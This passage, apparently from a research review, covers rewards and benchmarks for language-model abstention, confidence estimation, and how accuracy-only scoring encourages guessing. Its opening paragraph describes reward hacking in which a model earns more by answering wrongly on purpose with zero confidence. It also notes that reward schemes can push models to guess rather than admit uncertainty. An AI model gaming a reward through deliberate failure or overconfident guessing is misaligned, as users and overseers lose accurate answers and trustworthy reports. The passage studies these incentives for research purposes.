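A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence earns 0. With k = 2 and p = 0.3, honest effort earns 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose. This holds whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2. When k is 1 or less, honest effort always earns more. Tan and colleagues found that this kind of hacking occurs on practical datasets when the reward allows it.

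They also connect these rewards to the exam rule. Suppose the model sits the exam at every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers whenever t is below its stated confidence c. If each threshold has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 1 − (1 − c)². A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each threshold below c, and the weighted losses add up to c². These are the rewards in the formula above with k = 1. Training on that formula therefore prepares the model for all thresholds, so the operator can choose one later.

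In Che and colleagues' experiments, training on stated confidence avoided the collapse. With the same mixture of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. However, the confidence came from a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt. The system therefore used pre-answer confidence, much like P(IK), although it generated an answer to every question during training. Tan and colleagues instead have the model state its confidence along with its answer. If the model states its confidence after the answer, the same reward trains post-answer confidence.

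### Better abstaining or better answering

Training that rewards both right answers and abstentions changes which questions a model can answer and which it declines. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects. The number of wrong answers after training equals the number before, minus the net number that training corrected, minus the number of previously wrong answers that the model now withholds.

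Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 30 questions, including 24 that it used to get wrong. If its other answers are unchanged, 16 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 22.9%. If training also corrects four more answers than it spoils, 12 of the 70 are wrong, or 17.1%. An outside filter on the original model can decline the same questions, but it can't correct any answers.

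TruthRL's advantage came almost entirely from such corrections. On average, the original models had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, and on 84.6% when semantic entropy was used to select the same number of questions to decline. The comparison may favor TruthRL, because it counts a refusal as justified if the original model was wrong, even if the trained model could now answer correctly. Although the TruthRL models could reason first, their abstentions therefore show no advantage over semantic entropy, which works much like an estimate of the success rate.

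Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and then applied an outside filter. With a probe as the filter, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, for which the error rate was 5.1 points lower. For the other two models, TruthRL had the lower error rate, by 0.3 points. The main benefit of the outside filter is that an operator can choose the coverage without retraining the model.

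Accuracy training often had the side effect of making Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence signals, including P(True) and semantic entropy, worse at ranking its answers. A probe refitted after training held up much better, so an operator who trains a model for accuracy also needs new labelled answers to refit it.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers also shape abstention through the tests they use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of these tests reward guessing, since under accuracy-only scoring a guess never scores lower than an abstention. Developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the incentive affects the finished model. Adding hallucination tests changes little if most other tests still reward guessing.

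*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. More than three-quarters of the answers from OpenAI's o4-mini are wrong, but it scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When the prompt explains how the test is scored and states that wrong guesses are not penalized, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate of the two.

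Kalai and colleagues call such prompts open rubrics and propose adding them to existing benchmarks. They tested them on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a post-answer trigger. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this reduced errors but lowered every model's score. With open rubrics, it raised the scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. Scores also rose at zero penalty, where the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

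Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that rewarding only right answers quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing, which supports the central step of the argument. It is harder to establish how strongly benchmark scores push developers toward models that rarely abstain. The main evidence is that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

Che and colleagues accept that penalties for errors give a rational test-taker the right incentive, but they object that a model trained directly on those penalties may learn to abstain on everything. This objection applies when developers use the scoring rule as a training reward, not when they use it only to compare finished models. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a further qualification, because accuracy-only training did not harm reliability when an outside filter made the final decision about whether to answer. A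 benchmark that scores only accuracy would still penalise that filter for every correct answer it withheld.

Open rubrics also test whether a model can adjust to a stated penalty. Moon's smaller models mostly failed to do this. The four larger models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.
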